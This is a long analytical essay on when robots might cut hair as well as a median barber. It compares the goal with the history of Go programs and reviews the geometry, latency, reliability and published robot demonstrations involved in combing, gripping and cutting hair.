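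He attributes this jump to the fact that hardly anyone had been trying. Go programming was a small field with little money, so a well-funded team could make many years' worth of overdue improvements at once. In an industry that already spends heavily, firms look for every improvement they can find, which leaves few big jumps for a newcomer. Christiano therefore expects far fewer events like AlphaGo if investment in AI reaches trillions of dollars, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

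Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones. He said Elo is the obvious measure of strength in Go, and anyone who switches to stones in hindsight may have searched for a measure that makes past progress look smooth. He called going from 5 dan amateur to 9 dan professional in four years "a HELL of a leap", and he suspected that the programs of 2012 had reached their ranks only under narrow conditions, such as fast games.

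Christiano had a good answer to the point about units. By "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, so he hadn't switched measures, and Yudkowsky accepted this. Grace had also published the graph in 2013, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky's doubt about the starting level is harder to dismiss. Christiano puts the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 dan, while Bostrom puts Zen at 6 dan in fast games that year. At a stone a year, the choice between them moves the trend by one or two years.

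The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the better argument for Yudkowsky's side, in a comment quoted on Astral Codex Ten. Progress in Monte Carlo tree search had stagnated before AlphaGo, and in 2021 programs that used it without neural networks were still far weaker than the human champions. The line on the graph continued because researchers found a new method just as the old one stopped improving. A forecaster who extended the line in 2014 would have been counting on that discovery without knowing what it would be.

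The ranks support Gwern. Zen was 6 dan in 2012 if Bostrom is right, and the best commercial programs were still 6 dan in 2015. Website ranks are coarse and they drift, but three years at one rank looks like a stall. At a stone a year, programs should have gained about three stones. By DeepMind's conversion, the single-machine version of AlphaGo was about four stones stronger than Crazy Stone, and the cluster version was about five stones stronger. That made up for the stall and put AlphaGo one or two years ahead of the stone-a-year trend.

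Christiano's reading is more useful for dating the milestone. The long-run trend already included earlier changes of method, such as the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and it gave a better date than the recent slowdown did. But "a sudden rise in investment" is only part of the explanation. More money for the methods of 2012 would probably have produced faster random playouts. The decisive idea was to use deep networks, which had already transformed image recognition, and a couple of people at Facebook reached several dan with them without a team the size of DeepMind's. If DeepMind had never tried, programs like Zen and darkfmcts3 would most likely have reached professional strength anyway, perhaps a few years later and in smaller steps.

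### Go with a human's supply of games

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about future milestones, has also asked about a harder version of the Go milestone, in which a program must beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players have played. This removes AlphaGo Zero's biggest advantage, which was practically unlimited practice.

Someone who plays five games a day for thirty years plays about 55,000 games. After 36 hours of self-play, at about 19 games a second, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. It needed around 2.5 million games, about 45 times the human's total. The original AlphaGo doesn't qualify either, because its value network alone learned from 30 million games. Unless someone has since found a way to train a Go program on far fewer games, this version of the milestone remains unmet.

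Anyone wording a fair limit would have to decide whether a program may study other people's games as well as play its own, since human players do both. They would also have to decide whether search counts as practice. Somebody could call AlphaGo Zero's simulations extra practice, but human players also imagine sequences that they never play.

The restricted version may be the better guide to other skills. Beating Lee showed that a program could master Go with millions of attempts, but it showed very little about what a machine can learn from thousands. A robot that practises on real hair is much closer to having thousands of attempts.

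### What carries over to other forecasts

Effort can increase suddenly, and a trend line based on small teams' progress doesn't account for that. In 2014, a forecaster could have asked what would happen if a large company put fifteen good people on Go. Champandard's colleagues did ask, and their answer was better than most of the published dates. The same question is useful for any skill that only a few people have tried to automate, but less so once large firms have already spent heavily on it.

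The claim that machines pass quickly through the human range needs more caution, because Grace finds that Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman. That fits a rate of about one stone a year, since there are 35 grades between a 30 kyu beginner and a 6 dan. Only the last part was quick. Programs went from 6 dan in 2015 to beating the world's top-ranked player in 2017, and they needed a new method to do it. Brundage supports the claim with AlphaGo's hardware tests, where more processors alone took the program from amateur to professional strength, and with Atari video games, where programs were near human level only around 2014 and 2015 before moving well past it. Forecasters should allow for a short final stretch once a machine is at the level of a strong amateur, but a machine at beginner level could stay below the experts for decades.

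Two features of Go made that final stretch shorter than it might be elsewhere. More computation improves the choice of move, so DeepMind could make AlphaGo stronger by running it on more processors. Go also requires no physical skill, whereas a robot arm cutting hair gains little from more computation once the cut is planned and still has to move the blade.

The other difference is the standard of success. A Go program is better than the champion once it wins more than half of their games, however badly it loses the rest. But no shop would keep a robot barber that gave 99 excellent haircuts and cut the hundredth customer's ear, even though its average would be superb.

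## What a good haircut requires of a robot

To give a scissors cut, a barber agrees on a style with the customer and looks over their head and hair. The barber then lifts a section of hair, holds it taut, chooses where to cut, and cuts, repeating this a few hundred times. At the end, the barber compares the two sides and trims whatever is uneven. A robot at step 3 of the ladder would have to do all of this.

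Researchers have written far more about drawing hair than about cutting it. In *Haircutting Robots*, Li (2025) found 820 papers on modelling, animating and editing hair in computer graphics, but only 30 on brushing, combing, washing and scalp massage. Li found little on haircutting itself beyond his group's own work, a few patents and some online videos.

*Haircutting robots*, a second review by Huang, Khan and Li (2026), divides the job into three parts borrowed from mobile robotics. Localisation is working out where the tool is relative to the head. Coverage planning is finding a path that takes the tool over all the hair, usually in several passes. Compliant control makes the arm give way when something pushes against it. *TeleHairing* (Huang, Vilkki and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Khan and Li for the further problems of making decisions in real time, coping with different kinds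 of hair, and meeting each customer's wishes. Li is an author of all these works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

### Agreeing on the style

If a customer asks for two centimetres off, the robot has to turn that into instructions it can follow, such as a target length for each point on the scalp. This is easy with straight hair but harder with curly hair, because cutting two centimetres off each strand doesn't shorten the visible length by two centimetres.

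A curl shaped like a perfect corkscrew, 10 mm across and dropping 20 mm with each turn, contains $\sqrt{20^2 + (10\pi)^2}$, or about 37 mm, of hair per turn. To make the curl hang 20 mm shorter, the robot must remove 37 mm. If it stretches the hair straight and removes 20 mm, the curl will hang only 11 mm shorter. Real curls are less regular, and their tightness can vary across one head, so no single correction works everywhere. Water also makes hair hang straighter and stretch more, so a robot that cuts wet hair has to predict how it will dry. The Chinese robot barber that Libero described avoids that prediction by cutting only dry hair.

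Li suggests showing customers a preview by editing the hair in their own picture with software. This should catch some misunderstandings that would lead even an accurate robot to cut the wrong style. But a picture doesn't specify lengths, and the software may draw a style that the customer's hair can't hold. Yoo, Dennler and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusion in Assistive Haircare Robotics*, point out that hair type limits which styles are possible and affects which tools, speeds and forces are comfortable. A combing motion that suits straight hair can permanently damage curly hair, so the robot has to identify the hair type before it starts combing.

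### Finding the head and the hair

The face and ears give a camera clear landmarks, but hair covers most of the scalp. This makes hair length hard to measure, because length runs from root to tip and cameras mostly record the outer layer.

Hair is also difficult to model. In *Learning Latent Volumetric Dynamics for Multimodal Goal-Conditioned Robot Manipulation of Hair*, Zhao, Yoo and colleagues (2026) describe it as thousands of thin strands that press against each other and have physical properties that a robot can only partly observe. The best methods for reconstructing every strand in 3D take several minutes, which is too slow for a robot that has to respond as the hair moves. The team's combing robot uses a simpler model, a grid of 524,288 cells, each about 5 mm across. Each cell records whether it contains hair and which way the hair runs.

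That is enough detail for combing, but a 5 mm step would be obvious in a short haircut. Shrinking the cells to 1 mm would multiply their number by 125, to about 66 million, and still wouldn't reveal the hair underneath. The robot in *Front Hair Styling Robot System Using Path Planning for Root-Centric Strand Adjustment* (Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limit. It takes depth images from one viewpoint, so it can't plan paths through areas that are out of view. A CT scan would show the inside of a hairstyle, but barbershops aren't going to X-ray every customer.

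Computer graphics has made progress on modeling hair since 2007, when *A Survey on Hair Modeling* called the main problems in styling, simulating and rendering it "often unsolved". Newer methods can build a detailed model from a single camera view by using learned patterns of how hair usually lies. Typical hair is fine for a film character, but a barber needs to know about this particular customer's hair. A learned pattern could easily smooth over a patch that somebody cut too short last month.

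### Lifting and holding a section

Barbers deal with hidden roots by lifting the hair. They slide a comb in near the scalp, draw a thin section away from the head, and grip it between two fingers. This pulls the section straight from scalp to fingers, so the barber can see how long it is.

Lifting a section of hair and holding it taut for cutting is probably the hardest movement in a haircut for a robot. The robot has to pick up roughly the right amount of hair, keep the strands parallel and pull them equally taut. Slack strands end up longer than their neighbours. Pulling too hard hurts, and stretched hair springs back shorter after the cut. Cameras can't easily check any of this because the comb and fingers block the view. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *TacHair* that hair can drift sideways across a tool while staying in contact with it, and that correcting for this by touch raised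 their robot's success at simply stroking hair from 42.9% to 62.3%.

A robot also needs to measure the force it applies. *Design and Evaluation of a Hair Combing System* (Dennler, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that locates hair, plans paths through it and follows them with a comb. According to Li, the robot had no force sensor, and some users thought it pulled too hard on the wigs.

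The other hand holds the scissors. It must bring the blades alongside the fingers without touching them, and keep the blades in line while opening and closing them. If each arm has an independent position error of about 1 mm, the typical error in their relative position is about 1.4 mm. Both arms must also follow the head together when it moves, or one will pull on the hair that the other is about to cut.

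Li recommends clippers, which he says do a comparable job with much less risk of cutting the customer. They are also easier to control, since they only need to be switched on and off. This is good advice for short hair, but to cut longer hair on top, the robot still needs a second hand to hold the hair away from the head.

### Choosing the angle and the length

Li treats the head as a workpiece in a computer-controlled milling machine and the hairstyle as the target shape. The software plans a path for a tool that can move in three directions and tilt in two. Engineers already know how to plan such paths very accurately.

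The comparison works well for clippers held against the scalp but less well for scissors. A metal part keeps the shape the cutter leaves, while a barber cuts hair in one position and the customer wears it in another. If a barber holds every section straight out and cuts it 50 mm from the scalp, all the hair ends up 50 mm long. If the barber combs the hair down and cuts along a level line, hair rooted 100 mm higher ends up 100 mm longer. The robot has to work backwards from how the hair should fall to the position in which to hold and cut it.

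Small errors in angle matter. Tilting the fingers by 5 degrees across a section 40 mm wide leaves the hair at one end 3.5 mm longer than at the other.

Barbers usually match each new section to a little of the hair they have just cut. This saves measuring from the scalp every time, but errors can build up. If each section comes out half a millimetre shorter than the last, the hair is 5 mm too short after ten sections. A robot could avoid this by measuring every section from the scalp, if it could locate the scalp exactly. It would probably do best to use both methods and stop when their results differ.

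### Cutting next to a person who moves

A milling machine clamps its workpiece in place. A customer's head moves, and every robot responds to the movement late, because its camera has to take an image, its software has to find the head, and its motors have to act. If the head moves at speed $v$ and the delay is $t$, the head shifts by

$$d = vt$$

before the robot responds. Suppose the side of the head moves at a steady 0.2 m/s, which corresponds to a brisk turn of about 115 degrees per second, and the delay is 100 milliseconds. The head shifts 20 mm, enough to put an ear where the hair was.

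A 100-millisecond delay is realistic. In the TeleHairing experiments, a person steered a clipper around a mannequin's head by moving a phone. Huang and colleagues measured the time from detecting the phone's movement to the robot's next recorded position:

| Connection | Delay | Head shift at 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Local network | 75.6 ms | 15 mm |
| Through a relay in Finland | 95.7 ms | 19 mm |
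| Operator in Hong Kong, robot in Finland | 190.5 ms | 38 mm |

These delays don't include the time video takes to reach the operator or the operator's reaction time, so a remote barber would respond to a moving customer even later. A robot working by itself would avoid the long-distance link but still need time to interpret its images.

Once the robot responds, it also has to catch up with the head. For safety, the team limited the tool to 0.05 m/s, which makes any collision gentler but also means the tool takes longer to move out of the way. At that speed, closing a 20 mm gap takes another 0.4 seconds, even if the head has stopped.

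Ordinary swaying is much less of a problem, because at 0.01 m/s the head shifts only 1 mm in 100 milliseconds. Li proposes tracking the head and predicting where it will go. This should work for smooth movements, but not for sneezes, which nobody can predict from the previous few camera frames.

Compliant control reduces some of the remaining risk. In the simplest version, the arm behaves like a spring, pushing back with a force $F = kx$ when something displaces it by a distance $x$. With a stiffness $k$ of 1,000 newtons per metre, a 20 mm displacement produces 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag. At 100 newtons per metre, it produces only 2 newtons. But the softer arm is less accurate, because hair can pull it off course more easily. A tug of 1 newton moves it 10 mm, compared with 1 mm for the stiffer arm.

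Even 2 newtons is too much force from the point of a pair of scissors near an eye. Ears are difficult to work around because they are soft, stick out and sit where the barber needs to cut. Barbers fold the ear down with a finger, which is another task for the second hand. They also often rest part of the cutting hand on the customer's head, so the scissors move with it. A robot could do the same with a padded support. For small movements, this may work better than a faster camera, because contact moves the tool with the head without any computation.

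### Comparing, correcting and the cost of one bad cut

To compare the two sides, the robot has to comb them the same way, measure them and decide whether any difference will show. Equal lengths may still look uneven, because people's hairlines are rarely symmetrical and their hair grows in different directions. The robot can trim a side that is too long, but if one side is too short, it can only shorten the rest to match. The customer is then left with a shorter style than they asked for until the hair grows back, at about a centimetre a month.

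These permanent mistakes make reliability very demanding. Suppose a haircut takes 400 cuts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that is visible and impossible to correct, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of a clean haircut is

$$0.999^{400} \approx 0.67$$

If the robot made 99.9% of its cuts correctly, a third of customers would still leave with a visible mistake. For 95% of haircuts to have no visible mistakes, it could make at most one mistake in about 7,800 cuts, and for 99%, at most one in about 40,000.

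This is less daunting because many mistakes leave hair too long, and the robot can fix them with another cut. Suppose it makes one visible mistake per 1,000 cuts but can repair seven of every eight. It then makes one permanent mistake per 8,000 cuts, and about 95% of its haircuts have no permanent mistakes. The robot still has to notice its mistakes, so better inspection may help as much as better cutting.

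Cutting conservatively also helps. Suppose the errors in length follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and one cut in 1,000 is noticeably too short when the robot aims for the exact length. Aiming 1.1 mm longer reduces this to about one in 7,800. Customers would hardly notice the extra millimetre, and the robot could trim any section that was too long.

That calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes large ones extremely rare. If the errors come from sneezes and slipping combs, an extra millimetre gives little protection against a 20 mm shift. The robot could leave several centimetres spare on its first pass, but its last pass has to cut to the final length.

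Assuming that mistakes are independent is probably too pessimistic. A robot that misjudges one head may make several mistakes on it and none on the next. At one mistake per 1,000 cuts, the average is 0.4 per haircut. If mistakes always came in groups of four on the same head, only about one haircut in ten would have any. Builders should therefore report how many complete haircuts had a permanent mistake, since the same accuracy per cut can leave 67% of haircuts free of mistakes if they are independent, or 90% if they come in groups of four.

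### The same task seen from Go

Go programs could practise in a perfect simulation, but hair simulators are approximate. Zhao and colleagues built one that limits how far strands can stretch, bend and twist as a comb moves through them. A robot that learned from it could style seven real wigs without further training, so a simulation doesn't have to be exact to be useful. But the simulator covers combing, and when a real wig didn't move as predicted, the robot could look again and make a new plan. Replanning helps much less when a robot has already cut off too much hair.

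Scoring is harder too. The researchers could measure the distance between the hair and the goal when the goal was a particular shape, but they asked 58 people to rate the results when it was a written description. A haircut needs both kinds of score, because a robot can measure evenness but only people can judge whether the cut suits the customer.

Resetting a Go board takes no time, but a robot needs a new wig or a new volunteer after each practice haircut, and a bad cut on a volunteer can draw blood. At 45 minutes per haircut, a single robot working day and night would need about 420 years to match the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Even for combing, Zhao and colleagues say that collecting data on real hair is slow and expensive because hair tangles and is difficult to put back as it was.

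Haircutting is easier than Go in some ways. Customers want the robot to succeed, whereas a Go opponent looks for a program's weaknesses. The robot only has to match a median barber, and many customers ask for similar cuts. It might therefore need far less practice than AlphaGo Zero did, especially if it can start by copying barbers.

### Which difficulties each step avoids

The lower steps of the ladder are easier mainly because the clipper guard, a plastic comb, keeps the blades a fixed distance from the scalp.

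| Difficulty | Step 1: one length | Step 2: blended lengths | Step 3: scissors and comb | Step 4: any ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | One number | Several lengths and where they meet | One requested style | Whatever the customer asks for |
| Finding hidden roots | Guard rests on the scalp | Guard rests on the scalp | Needed | Needed |
| Using two hands | Mostly avoidable | Mostly avoidable | Needed | Needed |
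| Cutting too short | Guard largely prevents it | Possible where lengths meet | Possible at every cut | Possible at every cut |
| Customer moving | Attendant can help | Attendant can help | Attendant can help | No attendant |

At step 1, going over the same place twice does no harm, so the robot can fix a missed patch with another pass, and the calculation with 400 risky cuts hardly applies. The robot still has to cover the whole head, press gently and avoid the ears.

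A US patent, *Automatic hair cutting apparatus*, uses the scalp in the same way. The end of its cutter stays in contact with the head as it moves over all the hair, cutting each place to a stored length. This contact means the machine doesn't need a camera to find the roots. The stored length can also vary from place to place, so the design is meant for step 2, where the robot has to track its position on the head. If it runs a short guard 10 mm too high, it leaves a line that it can remove only by cutting the hair above the line shorter.

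Step 3 adds nearly all the other difficulties, although the builders can still choose easy hair and keep an attendant nearby. In 2025, Li called full autonomy "currently not feasible" and proposed that one barber supervise about five robots and take over when something went wrong. The first three steps would allow this arrangement. The barber could free a trapped comb or finish a difficult fringe, but couldn't put back hair the robot had already cut.

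## Robots that have combed, styled and cut hair

Robots have cut people's hair, but mostly in demonstrations on the builder or a colleague. University researchers have measured their robots' performance more carefully, but those robots have mostly combed wigs. TeleHairing, the remote-control experiment by Huang and colleagues, instead put clippers on a laboratory arm that followed a path around a mannequin, but nobody assessed the quality of a haircut.

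### Clippers on a live head

Intelligent Automation, a company, used a general-purpose robot with three arms, three cameras and 29 separate directions of movement to cut the hair of a volunteer named Tim, Tom's Guide reported. A remote operator controlled the robot, according to NBC News Clone's *Robot barber shaves human head for charity*, an unofficial copy of an NBC item. Tim got a buzz cut, which is step 1 of the ladder. Step 1 allows an attendant, but an operator who steers the clippers is doing the barber's job. The demonstration is evidence that a robot arm can run clippers over a live head, but it doesn't show whether software could have guided the arm.

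Hackaday's *You May Trust Driverless Cars But Do You Trust Driverless Barbers* (2019) describes a more automatic machine called Buzz, which scanned the customer's neck and calculated how to move a trimmer along it. Trimming the neck is only a small part of step 1. The writer noticed that the machine's screen read "Calibrated Bad" and couldn't tell what would happen if the customer moved.

Byron Knoll's home-built clipper robot of 2025 went further. It cuts hair in about 15 minutes and has three length settings. Someone has to fold the ears out of the way, which the ladder allows up to step 3. The robot is at step 2 if the three lengths blend without a visible line, and otherwise at step 1.

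### Wighton's scissors robot

Shane Wighton, an engineer who runs the YouTube channel Stuff Made Here, built a robot in 2020 to cut his own hair with scissors while barbershops were closed for the pandemic.

His robot lifts the hair with a vacuum and clamps it with a gripper for cutting, so it doesn't need to slide a comb in near the scalp and draw out a section as a barber would (Coward, *This Terrifying Robot Will Give Haircuts to the Very Brave*). The user paints lengths onto a 3D model of the head, which gives the robot a target for every part of the scalp without any conversation about style.

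Robotic Gizmos' *Building a Robot Barber* lists ordinary parts for the robot: an Intel depth camera, a small hobby microcontroller and stepper motor drivers. It describes the haircut as promising but imperfect, "especially in the back". Wighton's wife declined to try the robot, according to Hackaday's *A Robotic Stylist for Your Lockdown Lengthened Locks* (2020). In the description of his video, *I made a robot to cut my hair with scissors*, Wighton called it a first-generation machine and imagined a later one producing a mathematically perfect fade from one side of the head to the other.

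Wighton's robot is the best-documented attempt at step 3, and it is six years old. It seems to have cut his hair to roughly the intended shape, but the back probably would not have satisfied a paying customer.

| Robot | Tool | Step attempted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Automation | Clippers | 1, with a person steering | News items about one volunteer |
| Buzz | Trimmer | Part of 1 (the neck) | Mostly posts on Twitter |
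| Knoll | Clippers | 2, if the lengths blend | A home-built machine |
| Wighton | Scissors | 3 | A video by the builder, with visible flaws in the cut |

One good haircut is weak evidence that a robot's next one will be good. If a robot ruined one in five haircuts, a video of a single cut would show a good one 80% of the time. To be 95% confident that a robot ruins fewer than one haircut in twenty, a builder would need about 59 good ones in a row, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. Hobbyists have no reason to run that many trials, but anyone planning to sell haircuts does.

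### Shaving demonstrations and the Chinese kiosks

IEEE Spectrum's *Remotely Operated Robot Takes Straight Razor to Face of Brave Roboticist* describes a shaving robot that preceded the arm Hsu reported from Vienna in 2026. A person controlled the robot as it shaved John Peter Whitney. At Disney Research, Whitney had developed actuators that use tubes of air or water to carry forces from one robot to another. Such a system can let the operator feel what the blade is touching.

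Shaving requires very good control of force, and a straight razor cuts skin more easily than clippers with a guard. So the older demonstration suggests that machinery gentle enough for a haircut already exists, at least when a person provides the judgement. The Vienna demonstration adds less evidence than it seems to, because it was part of a keynote meant to sell. The customer was also the founder of a robotics company, who was unusually cooperative and knew what the arm was about to do.

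If the reports of robot barber kiosks in China are accurate, they are ahead of all these machines, because they cut strangers' hair for money. But the reports in Vending Times and Libero are second-hand and may not describe the same product. Somebody could confirm the story without much effort by identifying the maker or operator, visiting a working kiosk and watching twenty customers in a row.

Even if the report is accurate, the kiosks' place on the ladder is unclear. Libero's robot cuts only men's dry hair, which rules out step 4. It could still be at step 2 or 3, and running without a technician would be more than either step requires. For now, the kiosks are a reason to look harder at China before declaring that no robot gives good haircuts, but not to move the date of the milestone.

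### Combing without hurting anyone

A scissors cut depends on combing, and combing hurts when tangles jam in front of the comb. *Detangling hair using feedback-driven robotic brushing* (Hughes, Plumb-Reyes and colleagues, 2021) models a tangle as two hairs wound around each other, fixed at the scalp and free at the tips. A comb moving down the pair pushes the twists towards the tips. The twists soon escape if the comb starts low, but if it starts near the scalp, they pile up faster than they can get out, and the comb sticks. In this model, it is therefore better to start at the ends and work upwards, as people with long hair already do.

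The robot turned this into a procedure. It photographed the hair and estimated its curliness from the edges in the picture,

$$R_c = \left|\frac{\sum G_y}{\sum G_x}\right|$$

where $G_x$ and $G_y$ measure how sharply the brightness changes across and down the image. Straight hair hanging down produces edges in only one direction, so $R_c$ is near 0, while for curly hair it approaches 1. The curlier the hair, the lower the robot started its first stroke.

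A sensor behind the brush measured the force ten times a second. The researchers had found a pain limit by brushing hair with a sensor-equipped brush and noting when it began to hurt. If the force reached that limit, the robot abandoned the stroke and started the next one lower. If the force stayed well below the limit, the robot started the next stroke higher. It finished once it was brushing the full length and the peak force had stopped changing much.

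The team tried this on wigs of varying curliness, which they tangled again between tests by shaking them upside down for 10 to 15 seconds. When the robot repeated strokes from the same height, the force was highest on the first stroke and levelled off after about three. Starting lower reduced the peak force considerably, while brush speed made little difference. The robot only had to brush straight down through hair hanging from a fixed head, which is much simpler than parting hair for a cut. But the rule of stopping at a measured pain limit would be just as useful in a robot barber.

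Dennler and colleagues developed software to plan paths for combing hair. It estimated from an image which way the hair ran at each point. A person clicked on a starting place, and the software traced a path that followed the hair. For comparison, another program took the shortest route to the bottom. The team asked 48 people online to rate how effectively the paths would brush the hair, from −3 to 3. The shortest routes scored 0.32, the paths that followed the hair 0.89, and paths drawn by a person 1.22.

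Thirty people then watched videos of the robot combing three wigs. Of the 31 responses that mentioned how the hair lay at the end, 25 were favourable. But in 19 responses, mostly about the short wig, people said the comb seemed to reach only the outer layer, and in 15 they said the robot used too much force. By the arm's own estimates, the highest force was below 15 newtons and most peaks were below 5. Nobody felt these forces, because the pandemic prevented in-person tests.

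For a haircut, the complaint that the comb reached only the outer layer of hair matters more than the complaint about force, because a barber has to lift sections of hair with the comb.

### Combing towards a chosen style

Two later projects gave the robot a goal. In *Front Hair Styling Robot System Using Path Planning for Root-Centric Strand Adjustment*, a team at the University of Tokyo had a small robot arm comb the front of a mannequin's hair to match a photograph of the desired hairstyle. The software compared the direction of the hair in that photograph with its direction in a picture of the mannequin, found where they differed most, and planned strokes starting at the roots. After each round of combing, it took another picture and repeated the process.

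The final hair direction differed from the target by an average of 0.488 radians, or about 28 degrees. When the robot picked at random which target strands to follow, the difference was 0.726 radians, or about 42 degrees. Random choice is a weak baseline, and an average error of 28 degrees still leaves a lot of hair pointing the wrong way. The test used one mannequin with stiff hair sprayed with water, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

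Zhao and colleagues used the Tokyo method as a baseline for their own robot, DYMO-Hair. Before moving, their robot uses a neural network to predict how each of many possible strokes would change the hair. It carries out part of the best plan, then looks at the hair again. The network learned from about 10,000 simulated changes to ten hairstyles.

In simulation, the team tested each method on seven new hairstyles, with three starting arrangements of each and five runs per arrangement. DYMO-Hair's final error was 22% lower than the Tokyo method's, and its success rate was 42 percentage points higher.

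The researchers chose a generous definition of success, though, and they chose it after looking at their results. The remaining error had to fall below 90% of its starting value for one arrangement and below 70% for the other two, so a robot could succeed with most of the original error still in place. That may be reasonable for comparing two methods, but a customer would expect far more.

People could also ask DYMO-Hair for a style in words. An image generator drew the requested style, and the robot combed the hair using the drawing as its target. On a seven-point scale, online raters scored the results 1.6 points higher than those of a version in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general AI model that handles images and text, chose the strokes using the same kind of drawing. Gemini did no better with the drawing than without it, so it probably had more trouble predicting what a comb would do to the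 hair than understanding the request.

In the tests on real wigs, the paper shows DYMO-Hair moving the hair towards the target styles, while the Tokyo method failed in both direct comparisons. The paper gives examples rather than a success rate. The wigs were straight or wavy, and the researchers don't expect the trained network to work on tight curls, which the simulator doesn't model. They also gave the robot the exact shape and position of the mannequin's head in advance, which a robot barber wouldn't normally have for a customer.

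Neither robot is on the ladder, because neither cuts hair. Both are learning to move hair into a chosen arrangement. Step 3 requires this skill, but with much finer control than either has demonstrated.

### Holding hair on a living person

In *Soft and Compliant Contact-Rich Hair Manipulation and Care*, Yoo, Dennler and colleagues (2025) built the gripper that comes closest to a barber's grip. It has two soft silicone fingers, each 105 mm long and bent by internal cords, and its parts cost $375. The robot estimates how hard it is pressing by watching the fingers deform and measuring the load on the motors that pull the cords.

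The team first compared it with an ordinary rigid gripper on a mannequin wearing a wig. Each gripper pushed a set distance into the hair, closed and lifted:

| Depth into hair | Rigid: peak force | Soft: peak force | Rigid: hair grasped | Soft: hair grasped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 1.11 N | 1.09 N | 4.0 mm | 5.0 mm |
| 4 mm | 3.38 N | 1.38 N | 20.0 mm | 18.7 mm |
| 6 mm | 7.67 N | 1.98 N | 25.0 mm | 22.5 mm |

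The last two columns give the circumference of the bundle of hair. At 6 mm, the soft gripper pressed about a quarter as hard and picked up a bundle with a circumference only 10% smaller. The lower force is worth the smaller bundle for a robot that doesn't know exactly where the scalp is, because an error of a few millimetres in depth no longer matters much.

Then 12 people aged 20 to 27, with hair from 25 to 508 mm long, let the robot pat their heads, run its fingers through their hair, and grasp a bundle near the scalp for three seconds. All 12 said they generally felt safe. One had doubted that the robot would work on braids and was pleasantly surprised, and another wished it could cut hair too.

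Each person tried the soft gripper with and without force feedback. They rated it more effective with feedback on all three tasks, but clearly more comfortable on only one, grasping hair. Nobody tried the rigid gripper, so the study doesn't show that people prefer soft fingers. The participants were young and had no mobility limitations, while the researchers hope to help older and disabled people.

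Yoo and colleagues have shown that a robot can grip live people's hair comfortably and adjust to their head movements. Their robot didn't control how much hair it caught, though, and a barber needs even sections. The remaining part of step 3 is gripping hair accurately enough to cut it.

### TeleHairing in detail

The TeleHairing experiments of October 2026 are the most careful measurements of a robot moving clippers around a head. Huang and colleagues mounted ordinary clippers on a UR10e, an industrial arm with six joints. The operator held a phone whose camera tracked a printed marker, and the robot copied the phone's movements while a second camera sent the operator video. In each trial, the operator guided the clippers from the back of a mannequin's head to the crown and back. The team ran 10 trials over a local network, 10 through a relay server in Finland, and 10 with an operator in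 Hong Kong.

The total delay rose from 75.6 milliseconds locally to 190.5 milliseconds from Hong Kong. About 55 milliseconds always came from the robot's end, where the controller processed the command and the arm reported its next position. Most of the extra delay from Hong Kong came from the journey to the relay, which took 117 milliseconds. A better internet connection would shorten that journey but not the delay at the robot's end.

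For each trial, the researchers compared how far the robot had moved from its starting point with how far the operator had told it to move. They squared these errors, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large errors extra weight. The last column below is a separate calculation of how far the robot would trail behind because of the delay alone, at its top speed of 0.05 m/s:

| Connection | Typical error | Average peak error | Lag from delay at top speed |
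|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 6.7 mm | 27.3 mm | 3.8 mm |
| Relay | 5.1 mm | 19.6 mm | 4.8 mm |
| Hong Kong | 45.1 mm | 223.6 mm | 9.5 mm |
| Hong Kong, first 90% of each trial | 9.6 mm | 34.9 mm | 9.5 mm |

The 45.1 mm error comes almost entirely from the end of the trials. After finishing the path, the operator in Hong Kong quickly pulled the phone away. The robot's speed limit of 0.05 m/s kept it from following, and the recording stopped before it caught up. At that speed, closing a gap of 223.6 mm takes about four and a half seconds. If the samples were evenly spread, the typical error in the last tenth of a trial must have been around 140 mm to raise the overall figure from 9.6 to 45.1 mm.

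Leaving out that last tenth is reasonable, because the haircut would have been over by then. But it makes the comparison with the other connections slightly unfair, since their figures include the whole trial and might also improve without the last tenth.

A different person also operated the robot from Hong Kong, so the remaining difference between 9.6 mm and 5 to 7 mm could come from the distance, the operator or both. Having both operators use every connection would have helped separate the two effects. The relay trials had a lower error than the local ones despite a longer delay, so at these speeds a delay of 20 milliseconds seems to matter less than ordinary variation between trials.

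These errors also don't measure how far the clippers were from where they should have been on the head. The error would be zero if an operator steered the clippers into an ear and the robot followed perfectly. A robot that followed the right path slightly late would have an error of several millimetres, even though its clippers would still pass over the right hair if the head stayed still. Much of the typical error may come from this harmless delay, since the error is similar in size to the lag in the last column.

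The researchers also interrupted the control signal 23 times in five trials by covering the marker. The interruptions lasted two seconds on average, during which the robot drifted 6.5 mm. When the marker reappeared, the robot treated its current position as the new starting point and resumed with a movement of only 0.6 mm, instead of jumping to wherever the phone now was. This is a good design for a machine holding clippers, but a customer, unlike the mannequin, might move during those two seconds. In one further trial, the arm's safety system stopped it, and somebody had to reset it by hand.

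Huang and colleagues didn't assess haircut quality or test the system on people, so TeleHairing hasn't reached step 1. Intelligent Automation's demonstration had already gone further in one sense, since it cut a volunteer's hair. Unlike the demonstrations on people, TeleHairing provides numbers that other teams can try to beat.

### Recording a barber at work

The recordings Taiyadi Day was making in San Jose don't belong on the ladder, because no robot was cutting hair. They do show that a company is interested in a barber's hand movements.

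At Day's usual pace, one barber could record eight to ten haircuts in a full day, or roughly 2,000 in a year of 250 working days. That would be far more haircuts than the published robots have given, and they would be on real customers with different hair.

Day's cameras should capture where his hands go and much of what he sees. They won't directly record how hard his fingers pull on a section of hair, or how he feels a tangle before it hurts the customer. Hughes and colleagues needed a sensor to measure such forces, and Yoo and colleagues estimated them from the bending of soft fingers whose behaviour they had measured beforehand. A company that wanted this information from a barber could put pressure sensors in thin gloves, if the barber could still cut hair while wearing them.

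## How robots learn manual skills and how far more data can take them

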